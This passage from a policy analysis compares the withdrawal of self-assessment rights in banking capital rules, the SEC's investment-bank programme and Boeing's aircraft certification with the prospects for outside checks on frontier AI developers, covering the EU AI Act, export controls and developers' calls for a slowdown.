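The commerce ministry listed preventing misuse among its aims, so the controls weaken the claim that China will never restrain its own developers. But the controls mostly govern who gets the technology, so a company could comply without anyone having tested its model for dangerous capabilities.

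### Protection against other governments' rules

The closest parallel to the Basel talks is the dispute over Europe's AI Act. In November 2023 Reuters reported that France, Germany and Italy had agreed to oppose binding rules for the most general AI models and to support "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". France hoped that Mistral, a young French company, would compete with American developers, and Germany hoped the same of Aleph Alpha. The final Act included binding duties but kept a code of practice as one way to meet them.

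The Act's strictest duties for these models now fall mainly on American companies, so the US government has a reason to object. In April 2025, according to press reports, the Trump administration urged the Commission to abandon the draft code. The Commission published the code three months later.

The EU has been more willing to delay rules that affect its own businesses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, by up to 16 months. It did not propose a similar delay for developers of the most capable models, and its power to fine them began on schedule in August 2026. This is what one would expect if governments protect national champions, because delaying the high-risk rules helps thousands of European firms, while delaying the rules for the most capable models would help mostly foreign ones.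 However, the technical standards for high-risk systems were also late, which was a practical reason to wait.

### Developers who support slowing down

European banks and the French government wanted broadly the same thing from the Basel talks. It is less clear what AI developers want from governments, because the leaders of several companies have publicly supported slowing AI development.

An AI company that slows development alone loses customers, while its rivals' models remain just as dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

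On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the company leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. In November, for *AI & Antitrust*, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about a waiver. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

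The experts' caution is understandable because an agreement to delay dangerous models could also keep prices high and shut out new competitors. If the law imposed the same delay on everyone, companies would not need an agreement. Developers' support for such a law would be better evidence of their sincerity than their support for a voluntary slowdown, since each can blame the others for preventing a voluntary one.

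On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop commitments to pause on its own. The signers included AI safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster. By 24 November, the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

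The criticism is serious, but a company could sincerely want a common rule and still refuse to stop alone. Either way, developers have publicly acknowledged the danger, and that matters most to a government. A minister defending a bank's models could say that the bank considered them sound, but an American official who resisted outside checks on AI would have to explain why the government was less worried about the danger than the companies themselves.

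### Whether the mechanism is stronger for AI

National protection could be stronger for AI than for banking because there are fewer firms. Only a few American companies work at the frontier, and most of their serious competitors are Chinese. In 2017 the United States could press France to accept a floor because both belonged to a committee that had set common standards for decades. AI has no comparable committee. If the US government decided to shield its developers, only the EU would have a large enough market and the legal powers to apply much pressure.

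AI also matters more directly to national security than mortgage lending does, but that gives a government a reason to control developers as well as protect them. In June 2026, the US government issued an order against the newest models of Anthropic, one of the country's leading AI companies. It would have been very strange for France to shut down the main business of BNP Paribas, its largest bank, over a weakness the bank considered minor.

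So far, the US government has mostly tried to protect developers from American states and the EU while keeping its own freedom to intervene. The pattern is milder in banking, where France fought the floor in international talks but French banks still had to accept the ECB's corrections to their models. National protection is therefore most likely to entrench self-assessment against foreign regulators and state governments. It is weaker against the developers' own national government than it is in banking today, because that government has already shown that it will act. That could change once its departments and armed forces depend on a handful of American models, since it would then be protecting its own operations as well as the companies.

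## Cases in which self-assessment rights were withdrawn

European governments are still arguing over how far to limit banks' models, but American regulators are about to stop their largest banks from using their own models to set capital for lending. If such rights are hard to withdraw because of the jump in requirements that would follow, past investment, dependence on firms' expertise and governments' protection of national firms, then these factors should have been weak wherever a right was withdrawn.

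### The American floor of 2010

Section 171 of the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, known as the Collins Amendment, makes the capital rules for banks in general a minimum for the largest banks too. A bank on the advanced approaches therefore calculates its capital ratio twice, once with standardised risk weights and once with its own models, and the lower ratio counts.

Suppose a bank has capital of 10 and standardised risk-weighted assets (RWA) of 100, so its capital ratio is 10%. If its models produce RWA of 80, the modelled ratio is 12.5%, but the 10% still counts. If they produce RWA of 120, the ratio that counts falls to 8.3%. The models can therefore only lower the ratio that counts. Under this rule, a floor of 100% of standardised RWA, the bank has permission to use its models but no self-assessment right.

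Congress acted before any American bank had used the advanced approaches to set its capital requirement, which first happened in 2014. Banks therefore had no chance to pay out capital freed by the new models, and the cost of withdrawal was still close to C(0).

The regulators' own estimates for nine banking groups show that the lending models were worth little by 2025. *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise, reproduces these estimates.

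| How the requirement is set | Highest-quality capital required ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Banks' own models only | 764 |
| Standardised approach only | 858 |
| Whichever is stricter at each bank (the current rule) | 860 |
| The combined proposals of 2026 | 818 |

Without the floor, these banks could have held $94 billion less capital than under the standardised approach, and losing their models would have raised their requirements by 12%. With the floor, the models did not lower their requirements and added about $2 billion to them, because at some banks the modelled figure was higher than the standardised one.

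The largest American banks still had to maintain the models because the advanced approaches are compulsory for them. Using the models had therefore changed from a privilege to a duty. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that running two calculations created a burden without a corresponding benefit (Bowman (2026), in *Capital Rules for the Real Economy*).

### The proposal that failed

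In July 2023, the Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank regulators proposed to end large banks' use of internal models for credit and operational risk. Their proposal, *Regulatory Capital Rule* (Federal Register, 2023), would have required every bank with at least $100 billion in assets to use standardised methods instead. Banks could still have modelled their trading risks, but under stricter tests and an output floor.

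The proposal would also have raised capital requirements, by an estimated 16% across the affected banks and about 19% for the largest. Some of its risk weights were higher than the Basel standard required. For example, it added 20 percentage points to the weights on mortgages, and it gave sound companies a low weight only if they had publicly traded securities. Debevoise notes that people outside banking criticized the mortgage weights and that pension funds objected to the securities requirement.

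Banks "fiercely campaigned" against the 2023 proposal, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Fed’s Bowman Wants to See Banks Boost Small-Business Lending* (2026). Their campaign included television advertising. In September 2024 Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, outlined a softer version that would have roughly halved the increase for the largest banks. The regulators never issued that version, and they formally withdrew the original proposal in March 2026.

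The campaign was mostly about how much capital banks would have to hold, but banks also cared about the models. *Fed casts doubt on future of Basel internal models in US*, a Risk.net article from before the 2023 proposal, reports their warning that the Fed could not both forbid models and keep its commitment not to raise capital requirements.

That warning is consistent with the Collins floor, which is based on the existing standardised approach. Basel's replacement for that approach is stricter in some respects. Suppose a bank's RWA are 100 under the old standardised approach, 115 under the new one and 105 under its models. If the regulator moved to the new rules but let banks keep their models, the bank could use 105, which is above the floor of 100. Without models it would have to use 115. The floor had removed the models' value under the current rules, but they could have regained it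 under the new ones.

### The proposal of March 2026

The new package would drop the same models. According to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), it would remove the advanced approaches from the rulebook and require banks subject to them to use a single standardised method for credit and operational risk. Other banks could choose the new method.

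This time the overall capital requirement would fall. The part that ends the models would, by itself, raise the largest groups' requirement for highest-quality capital by 1.4%. A separate proposal would cut the extra capital that eight very large banks hold because their failure would endanger the financial system, turning the rise into a 2.4% fall. Changes to the Fed's yearly stress test, which sets another part of the requirement, would bring the total fall to 4.8%, which Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* puts at about $42.1 billion.

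Bank lobbies that had fought the 2023 plan wanted the new proposal finished quickly. The Bank Policy Institute (2026) and four other business groups asked regulators to drop some new definitions but otherwise to finalise the proposal "expeditiously". None of the 19 main recommendations in their letter is to restore models for lending. The groups describe the modelled requirements as "generally not binding".

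The groups used the loss of the models to argue for relief. They said American regulators should require less capital for operational risk than Basel does, because the EU and the UK still let banks model their lending. They calculated that this would cut the eight largest banks' risk-weighted assets by $272 billion, or about $22 billion of capital at the basic 8% requirement. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations* (2026) reports that the banking associations thought the new proposal better than the 2023 one but still saw "areas of overcapitalization".

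No member of the Fed's Board argued for keeping banks' credit-risk models. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), Governor Lisa Cook welcomed replacing the advanced approaches. Barr, who voted against the package, objected to its lower capital requirements and its weak limits on trading models. Bowman supported ending credit-risk models, though she called this the proposal's "most significant deviation" from the Basel standard and acknowledged that it meant higher capital charges for American banks than for their foreign competitors.

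As of early December 2026, the old rules still apply. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that the Fed was preparing to finalise the new ones (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). The Board is due to vote on 10 December (Gayed, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, 2026). The bank lobbies want the new rules to become compulsory no earlier than January 2028, with an option to adopt them sooner.

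### Whether the floor or the lower capital made it possible

Withdrawal has become so easy because the Collins floor was imposed early. Banks lose no current saving when a permission is withdrawn, so supervisors need not worry about leaving them short of capital. The treatment of trading models supports this explanation. These models already count in both American capital calculations, so the floor never stopped them from lowering a bank's requirement, and regulators propose to keep them.

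Permission to use internal models could be worth a great deal to banks. Three financial trade associations studied the eight largest American banks and found that the new trading rules would raise risk-weighted assets for market risk by 89% under the standardised approach, but by 30% if banks combined it with models. FindKnowDo's *Industry Groups Ask Regulators to "Recalibrate" Basel III Rule Proposal* reports the figures.

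The same regulators are thus ending the use of models that save the largest banks nothing and keeping the ones that save them a lot. But they could also have chosen on merit. Prices change every day, so a bank can test a trading model against far more data than a model of company defaults, and Bowman cited robust data as the reason to extend the use of trading models.

The effect of lower capital is harder to isolate. Both the 2023 and 2026 proposals ended lending models, but banks fought the 2023 proposal, which raised capital, and mostly welcomed the 2026 proposal, which lowered it. However, the 2026 proposal also applied to fewer banks and came from different leaders under a different president. The regulators deny that they worked back from a target for total capital. Bowman had long considered some of the requirements excessive and might have cut them even if banks had never used models.

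Regulators and banks both wanted lower requirements, so it would be misleading to describe the package as a concession from reluctant regulators to reluctant banks. The lower total did remove the banks' main objection to standardised rules, and after 16 years under the floor they had little other reason to defend the models.

Lowering capital requirements also weakens the benefit of withdrawing internal models. A regulator may distrust models because they let banks hold too little capital. If the replacement package cuts requirements by 4.8%, it makes banks easier to compare but leaves them with a smaller minimum cushion against losses. Barr thought the cut unwise. Fed staff replied that it would raise the chance of bank failures by an "immaterial" amount, because American banks hold plenty of capital.

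### What American banks would keep

Banks would keep a simpler form of self-assessment for loans to companies. The proposal would give a loan a weight of 65% instead of the usual 100% if the bank's own rating system classified the company as investment grade, meaning unlikely to default. At the basic 8% requirement, the bank would need $5.2 million of capital for a $100 million loan instead of $8 million.

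This arrangement exists because American law bars regulators from relying on credit-rating agencies when they set risk weights, so someone else has to decide which companies are sound. The bank would have to use its internal ratings in important decisions, review them at least once a year and have independent staff validate them. Debevoise sees the rule partly as a way to use systems that banks built for the advanced approaches.

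Some of the old investment would therefore keep its value, which may have made the end of the models easier to accept. The new right is also much cruder, because a bank could move a loan between two risk weights but could not lower its capital requirement gradually by reducing its estimate of default. A bank would still have a reason to rate a doubtful company just above the line between the two weights, and the saving is large. Regulators expect risk-weighted assets (RWA) for corporate lending to fall by 18%, although this partly reflects other changes.

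The proposal would weaken the protection against optimistic trading models. AFREF (2026), which campaigns for stricter financial rules, objects that it contains no output floor. Barr pointed out that it would instead cap a bank's market-risk requirement at the standardised result. Using models could therefore lower a bank's requirement but never raise it. If the standardised method gives a requirement of 100, a bank whose models give 70 could use 70, and a bank whose models give 130 could use 100.

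Barr also argued that the double calculation ensured compliance with the Collins Amendment, which remains law. The United States could end up withdrawing a right that already had no practical value and making another right more valuable.

### The end of operational-risk models

In March 2016, the Basel Committee proposed abolishing banks' models of operational risk, which is the risk of losses from events such as fraud or lawsuits. It did so in its 2017 reform. The EU has applied the change since January 2025, and the new US package would also adopt it.

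The case for these models was weak. A bank usually had about a decade of records from which to estimate a loss so large that it should occur in only one year in a thousand. One very large legal settlement could change the estimate, and banks handled the lack of data in very different ways. The Committee had decided that the models were too complex and that nobody could usefully compare their results.

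The replacement is a formula based mainly on a bank's income. In Basel's version, the charge is 12% of the first €1 billion of a measure called the business indicator, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above €30 billion. A bank with an indicator of €40 billion would need

12% × 1 + 15% × 29 + 18% × 10 = €6.27 billion of capital.

A national regulator can also adjust the figure for the bank's past losses. The EU chose not to.

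In the United States, the old models had lost most of their benefit to the banks that used them. At the nine largest groups, lending models cut credit-risk risk-weighted assets (RWA) from $7,235 billion to $4,890 billion, but operational-risk models added $1,745 billion, cancelling about three-quarters of the saving. The proposed formula would reduce operational-risk RWA by 47%, to $927 billion.

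The proposal would benefit a bank whose own models set its capital requirement, but the standardised calculation usually sets the requirement for American banks. That calculation has no separate charge for operational risk, although the stress test covers some of it. Compared with the rules that bind these banks, the proposal would raise the requirement for operational risk by 14.9%. The Bank Policy Institute and its allies want a lower charge. They calculate that the proposal and the stress test together would require capital equal to 20.9% of revenue, compared with losses of 15.5% of revenue in 2008, the worst year on record.

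The dispute is again about the size of the charge, and the bank lobbies are not asking for their models back. Banks had invested in databases of past losses and in staff to model them, but they can still use the databases to manage risk. Supervisors did not need the banks' expertise to run the new formula, because most of its inputs come from a bank's accounts. Governments also protected their own banks less than they would have if one country had acted alone, because the Basel reform took the right from every country's banks.

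Part of this explanation may not hold outside the United States. Some European banks had used operational-risk models to hold less capital than a simple formula required, so they had more to lose. They also had seven years before the decision took effect in EU law.

### The narrower ban of 2017

The same reform ended or limited the IRB approach for some kinds of lending. Comparing the reform with the proposals of March 2016 shows which withdrawals the Committee abandoned.

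| Type of exposure | Proposal in 2016 | Decision in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | No IRB approach | No IRB approach |
| Banks | No IRB approach | Bank may still estimate probability of default |
| Companies with more than €50 billion in assets | No IRB approach | Bank may still estimate probability of default |
| Other large companies | Only the probability of default, if revenue exceeds €200 million | Only the probability of default, if revenue exceeds €500 million |
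| Specialised lending, such as project finance | No estimates by the bank | Bank may still estimate all three inputs |

Losing the right to model shares had little effect on most banks, because shares are a small part of their balance sheets. Lending to large companies matters much more. Suppose a bank lends €100 million to an unrated company. Its models estimate that it would lose 25% of the loan in a default, and its capital requirement is €3 million. Under the 2017 rule, the bank must use a fixed figure of 40% instead, which raises the requirement to €4.8 million. A complete ban on modelling such loans would have moved this one to the standardised approach and raised the requirement to €8 million.

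The Committee therefore chose a 60% increase in this example over one of 167%. It softened the change further by dropping the 1.06 multiplier on RWA under the IRB approach, which lowers those RWA by nearly 6%. Like the American package nine years later, the reform withdrew self-assessment rights but gave banks relief elsewhere.

The capital cliff would lead us to expect this outcome, but differences in the quality of the estimates could again explain it too. Banks have particularly little evidence on how much they lose when a large company defaults. They can learn more about the probability of default, for instance from companies' accounts and bond prices. A careful regulator might therefore withdraw only the right to estimate losses, even if there were no capital cliff.

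Supervisors' dependence on banks was less of an obstacle than one might expect, because supervisors only had to show that nobody had enough data for a reliable estimate, not that any particular bank's estimate was wrong. National protection was a greater obstacle, because the Committee needed the agreement of European regulators, who were resisting the output floor in the same negotiations. Banks kept part of the value of their past investment, since they could still use their models of default.

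### The investment banks' programme

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the largest securities firms use their own models to calculate capital if their parent companies accepted SEC supervision of the whole group. Five big investment banks that had no other group-wide supervisor joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

The programme was created partly out of national interest. A new EU law required foreign financial groups operating in Europe to show that a home supervisor oversaw the whole group. Without such a supervisor, the five firms faced more intrusive European rules.

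Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008 and sold itself to JPMorgan Chase. Its reported capital was still above the level the SEC considered sound, but lenders had stopped trusting the firm and withdrawn their money. In September, Lehman went bankrupt, Merrill agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, closed the programme on 26 September, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work".

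The end of the SEC's programme is a poor example of a regulator overcoming an obstacle to withdrawal. By then the SEC had no firms left to supervise under the programme, so it never had to order a functioning firm to raise more capital. It is also impossible to separate the effects of losing the programme from those of the crisis.

The case does show how weak supervision can leave a right in place until disaster ends it. The SEC's inspector general reported that month that staff had noticed serious risks at Bear Stearns before its collapse, including its concentration in mortgage securities, but had not made the firm reduce them. The programme had few staff for such large firms, and because it was voluntary, the firms were harder to confront. The staff probably depended heavily on the firms, but that did not keep the programme going once the firms were gone.

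Several of the investment banks had been about as indebted in the late 1990s as they were after the 2004 rule, so the common criticism that the rule let them borrow far more against each dollar of capital goes too far. The SEC also withdrew only part of the right to use models. It ended its supervision of the parent companies but kept the rule that lets large brokerage subsidiaries use models to calculate their own capital, and firms including Goldman Sachs still rely on it.

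### Boeing's authority to certify aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that aircraft designs are safe and that each new aircraft matches its approved design. It delegates much of this work to manufacturers. Boeing pays the employees who do the checks, but they act on the FAA's behalf. This is a self-assessment right of the substitution kind, because Boeing's finding can substitute for a government inspector's.

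Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Investigators found that the FAA had delegated most of the aircraft's certification work to Boeing and had not fully understood the software, partly because Boeing had played down its power. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of responding employees who did certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure.

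In November 2019 the FAA took back the power to issue the final airworthiness certificate for every new 737 MAX. It did the same for the 787 in 2022, after a series of manufacturing defects. Boeing kept its broader authority to check designs, but a December 2020 law gave the FAA more control over the employees who do the checking and over the delegation of checks on safety-critical features.

The crashes exposed a failure in the assessment of a design, but the power Boeing lost completely was the power to do the final inspection of finished aircraft. Expertise and staffing explain much of this. FAA inspectors could check finished aircraft one at a time, but taking back all delegated work would have been far harder. The agency's acting head told the Senate in March 2019 that doing so would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year.

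Losing the authority to do final inspections cost Boeing little compared with its other losses. Airlines pay most of an aircraft's price on delivery, so slower inspections delayed Boeing's income but did not stop it from selling aircraft. The grounding of the MAX fleet, which cost Boeing more than $20 billion, was a separate decision, and the FAA could restore or withhold Boeing's authority without grounding the fleet again.

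The United States had an interest in protecting Boeing, its only maker of large airliners and one of its biggest exporters, but this did not prevent the withdrawal. It may have caused delay, since China, the EU and many other countries grounded the MAX before the United States did. Foreign regulators' distrust then gave the American government a reason to be strict, because Boeing could not sell the aircraft abroad unless those regulators trusted the FAA's certificate.

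The FAA kept both limits for years. An early return of the authority became less likely in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. In September 2025 the agency let Boeing issue some final certificates for the 737 MAX and 787 again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. It said this would free inspectors to spend more time watching aircraft during production. Even where the FAA had the expertise to replace Boeing's check, doing so took more of its staff's time as the number of aircraft grew.

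### The cases compared

The table sets each case against the four mechanisms at the time of withdrawal.

| Case | Jump in requirements | Past investment | Dependence on firms' expertise | National protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US models for lending | Removed in advance by the 2010 floor | Large, but banks can reuse some of it | Low, since the Fed runs its own stress-test models | Sought lower total capital, not models |
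| Operational-risk models | Small or negative against US models, larger for some European banks | Moderate, with loss databases still useful | Low, because a formula based on accounts replaced them | Weak, since all countries acted together |
| IRB for shares, and advanced IRB for banks and large companies | Moderate, with partial relief | Models of default still count | Limited, because nobody had enough data | Strong, and probably helped to narrow the ban |
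| SEC programme | Never tested, since the firms had failed or left | No visible effect | High, but irrelevant by the end | Strong at the start, irrelevant by the end |
| Boeing's final certificates | Modest, mainly slower deliveries | No visible effect | Low for final inspection, high for design | Present, but outweighed by the crashes |

The jump in requirements was small, absent or untested in four of the five cases, which fits the idea that large jumps keep rights in place. But this section includes only cases in which a right ended, so it is easy to read too much into the pattern. Suppose that 80% of all self-assessment rights, including those that regulators leave in place, would involve only a small jump if withdrawn. Five rights chosen at random would then include at least four with a small jump about 74% of the time, even if the size of the jump had no effect on withdrawal.

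No complete list of such rights exists, so the share that has been withdrawn is unknown. The cases also overlap, since the Basel reform of 2017 produced two and shaped a third, and nearly all followed crises or crashes. Public anger or a new government could explain a withdrawal just as well as a weakness in the mechanism that makes these rights hard to withdraw.

The failed attempts are more informative than the five endings alone, because each can be compared with a withdrawal that regulators pursued. In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed a broad ban on lending models and settled for a narrower one with a smaller increase in capital requirements. In 2023 American regulators tried to end lending models while raising capital requirements and failed. In 2026 they tried again while lowering the requirements and met little resistance on the models. In both pairs the less costly version got further.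 Two pairs cannot prove a cause either, particularly since the American one spans a change of president.
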